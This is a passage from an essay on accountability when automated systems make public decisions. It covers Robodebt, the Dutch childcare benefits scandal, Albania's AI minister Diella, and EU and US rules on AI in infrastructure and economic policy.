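One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, and the official inquiry largely did too.

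The operators made mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes likely. The control room had no direct indicator of the coolant level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks that the pipe whose blockage began the accident was causing trouble, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Elish also describes the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided that the company was not criminally liable.

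A grid operator might have one minute to approve each of an AI's switching orders. If one of those orders blacked out a town, her name would be on it, although her employer had set the pace. An investigator would need a record of what she saw, how long she had and whether managers had discouraged her from rejecting orders. The people who set those conditions should also have to give evidence.

### Robodebt

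Two governments have shown what can happen when a state automates decisions about hundreds of thousands of people. Both used systems far simpler than general-purpose AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Claimants reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office had only their total earnings over a longer period, often a full year. The program divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the difference from the reported income as a debt.

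Averaging annual income across fortnights gives the wrong answer for someone with irregular work. A woman who earns nothing for six months while claiming benefits, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other six, has an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 a fortnight while she was claiming, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

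The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Broker Daily's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* (2023). The debts averaged roughly A$4,000 per person. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* notes that the scheme was linked to suicides.

People had approved the averaging, and anyone who understood it could predict its errors. The failures of accountability therefore had causes other than Matthias's responsibility gap.

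From 2017, a tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted each ruling and did not appeal to a higher body, whose decisions were public. People who contested their debts could therefore win while the program kept sending the same demands to everyone else. It stopped only when a case reached the Federal Court in 2019.

Explanation failed because officials misled the people who were supposed to check them. The *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), from Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for the cabinet. In 2017, Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

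It took more than ten years to establish who answered for Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July 2023, with 57 recommendations and a sealed chapter that referred people for investigation. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the commission changed its mind after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest, and began work only in April 2025.

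Both officials had retired by the time the findings came out in March 2026. The commission found too little admissible evidence to establish criminal offences. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The royal commission had been harsher, referring him for allowing the cabinet to be misled.

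Taxpayers bore most of the cost. By the time a court approved the final class action settlement in June 2026, the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, 2026, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*). About 125,000 people are due compensation (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In August, the company that funded the lawsuit went to an appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

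Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that the anti-corruption commission made no formal recommendations because it considered existing reforms sufficient to prevent the same kind of misconduct. The commission may be right about officials misleading a cabinet, but those reforms do not address the ten years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

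The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. Parents who made a small mistake could have to repay their entire childcare benefit. If a mother had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded the whole €10,000 back.

From 2013, a program that learned from past cases helped choose whom to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it scored applications for risk and how a foreign nationality could raise the score. An official then reviewed the riskiest applications by hand but was not told why they had scored high, so even with a human in the loop, the official could not have understood the program's choice or explained it to the parent.

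Parents could appeal, but for years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court agreed that the law required full repayment. Some parents who asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
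|---|---|---|
| People wrongly pursued | More than 400,000 | More than 40,000 recognised so far |
| From the start to the main inquiry's report | 8 years | About 15 years |
| Political consequences | The government that ran the scheme had already lost power when the inquiry reported | The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the same prime minister formed the next one |
| Individual consequences | Corruption findings against two retired officials, no charges | Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority |
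| Who paid | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |

The Dutch data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for how it used people's nationality, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Because one part of the state was paying another, the fines mattered more as a public judgement than as a punishment.

These cases suggest a more urgent problem than the philosophers' question. Both countries had people who were responsible, and victims had formal rights, but the victims had no quick way to turn one person's successful complaint into a change to the whole system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain part of the reason. When a government automates its decisions, the real choices move from the official at the counter to programmers and data analysts, who may work for a private contractor and whose work the public rarely sees.

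General-purpose AI would make this worse because an investigator can't check a large model's calculations on paper, as they can with Robodebt's arithmetic. But an AI could also help by reading every tribunal ruling on the day it came out and warning that the same error affected 400,000 other people, though only if someone wanted that warning.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania seems to have gone further than either country by putting an AI in the cabinet. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister for public procurement. He said it would make government contracts free of corruption.

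Diella is not legally a minister, because Albania's constitution allows only people who could serve in parliament to become ministers. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. A company that loses a contract unfairly therefore has a human to hold responsible, although Diella's title suggests otherwise.

*Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Diella began as a chatbot from the state's information technology agency, built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later, prosecutors were investigating the agency over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The investigation does not establish guilt, and the allegations concern the people who built Diella, not its decisions. Sula (2026), in *Albanie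 : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, nevertheless calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

Rama continued to defend Diella at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, saying Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions.

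Rama formally answers for Diella's decisions, but to judge whether it has made procurement cleaner, bidders would need to know which contracts it influenced, what it recommended, how often officials overruled it and how many losing bidders appealed successfully. The investigation also shows that removing officials from the final decision would not be enough to prevent corruption, because the people who control the software, its data and its maintenance contracts can still be bribed.

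### Rules for AI in infrastructure

The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The utility that uses it must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to supervise it, keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking these rules can reach up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

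These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category.

It is unclear how much of a grid controller the category covers, and a court may have to decide. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. An AI that dispatched power plants would not fit that description, because the grid could not function without it. But the Act's definition also includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property, which would seem to cover such an AI.

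The Act also gives people fewer protections for infrastructure than for other high-risk uses. If a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output, that person can demand an explanation of the AI's role in the decision. The Act excludes infrastructure systems from that right, and from the rule that public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. A household whose supply is cut off by an AI would have to rely on other laws.

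In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This guidance is sensible but voluntary. It recommends that the owners of plants and grids understand the risks, check whether they need AI at all, test it before use, keep a person in the loop and make sure the equipment can fail safely without it. It also advises that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

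North America's grid reliability standards, by contrast, are compulsory, and American regulators can fine a company more than $1 million a day for each violation. The standards contain no rules about AI, but they were written on the assumption that people run the grid. They require companies to staff their control rooms with certified operators, and they define an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel.

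The standards have no rules about AI, so a utility could use an AI system to advise its operators. If it let the system independently issue commands to other companies, it would have trouble showing that certified staff were doing the job. One advantage of having no AI rules is that the utility remains responsible for meeting the standards whatever software it uses. But the standards do not require it to test a model, record what the model recommended or report that an AI contributed to a failure.

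Some American states have acted on their own, including New York, which has chosen to audit how its utilities use AI. The state's Public Service Law lets the regulator order audits of a utility's operations. When a utility asks for a large rate increase, the regulator reviews whether the company has followed the audit's recommendations, which gives it a financial reason to cooperate. An audit can show what companies are doing, but it doesn't restrict them unless the regulator turns the findings into orders.

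Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mostly restricts the state's power to regulate computing, but it also requires anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This requirement does not give customers any way to contest a decision or recover their losses.

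Congress had passed no comparable law by 4 December 2026. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
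- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

The liability rule in the last of these would do the most for people who suffer a loss, because they could sue the developer as well as the utility. It could also lead a utility to take less care if it expected someone else to pay.

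All of these measures deal with companies, models or physical equipment, so they would touch an economic planner only at the edges:

| Measure | Would it reach an AI that plans an economy? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly. Deciding who receives benefits is high-risk, and so is assigning work on the basis of people's behaviour. Setting the output of steelworks is not on the list. |
| CISA guidance | Only where the planner sends commands to industrial equipment |
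| North American grid standards | Only where it gives instructions to the grid |
| New York's audit | Only through the utilities |
| Montana's law | Only where it controls critical infrastructure |
| Bills in Congress | They would bind the developer of the model, but not a government that chose to plan with it |

### Laws on delegating economic policy

No major legal system seems to expressly forbid a government from letting a machine set economic policy, but several older rules would hinder it.

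Some laws protect individuals. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Adding a token human approval doesn't necessarily get around this right. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself count as the decision if lenders relied on it heavily. But the right concerns decisions about particular people, and a plan that halves the country's steel production affects thousands of workers without being a decision about any one of them.

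German law lets an authority fully automate an administrative act only if a statute allows it and the act leaves no room for discretion or judgement. The UAE's new decree sets a similar limit. Economic planning consists almost entirely of judgement, so under a rule like Germany's an AI could calculate a plan but not adopt it. But the German rule covers acts addressed to particular cases, so it would not obviously apply to a national plan.

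In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a law in 1936 that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, partly because it gave public power to private parties. In 2025 the court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because a federal agency kept the final say. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably take advice from a company's AI but not let it make the decision. Nobody has tested how this applies to a model that the government owns. American agencies must also give reasons for their decisions, and a court could overturn one that rested on an output nobody could explain.

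Automation can also weaken people's rights by leaving them with no decision to enforce or challenge. In 2018 an Australian court ruled, by two judges to one, that a computer-generated letter telling a man how much tax he owed was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. He therefore could not hold the tax office to the lower figure in the letter. A government that let an AI allocate steel would need a law stating that its allocations count as official decisions, so that a steelworks could challenge them in court.

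Other laws specify who must decide. American law gives votes on interest rates to the members of a Federal Reserve committee, and only Congress can authorise federal spending. An AI could not cast those votes unless the law changed. But no rule prevents the members from following an AI's recommendation every time, and after some years the vote could become a formality. To prevent this, a legislature could require officials to publish each recommendation alongside their decision and reasons, so that the public could see how often officials disagreed with the AI.
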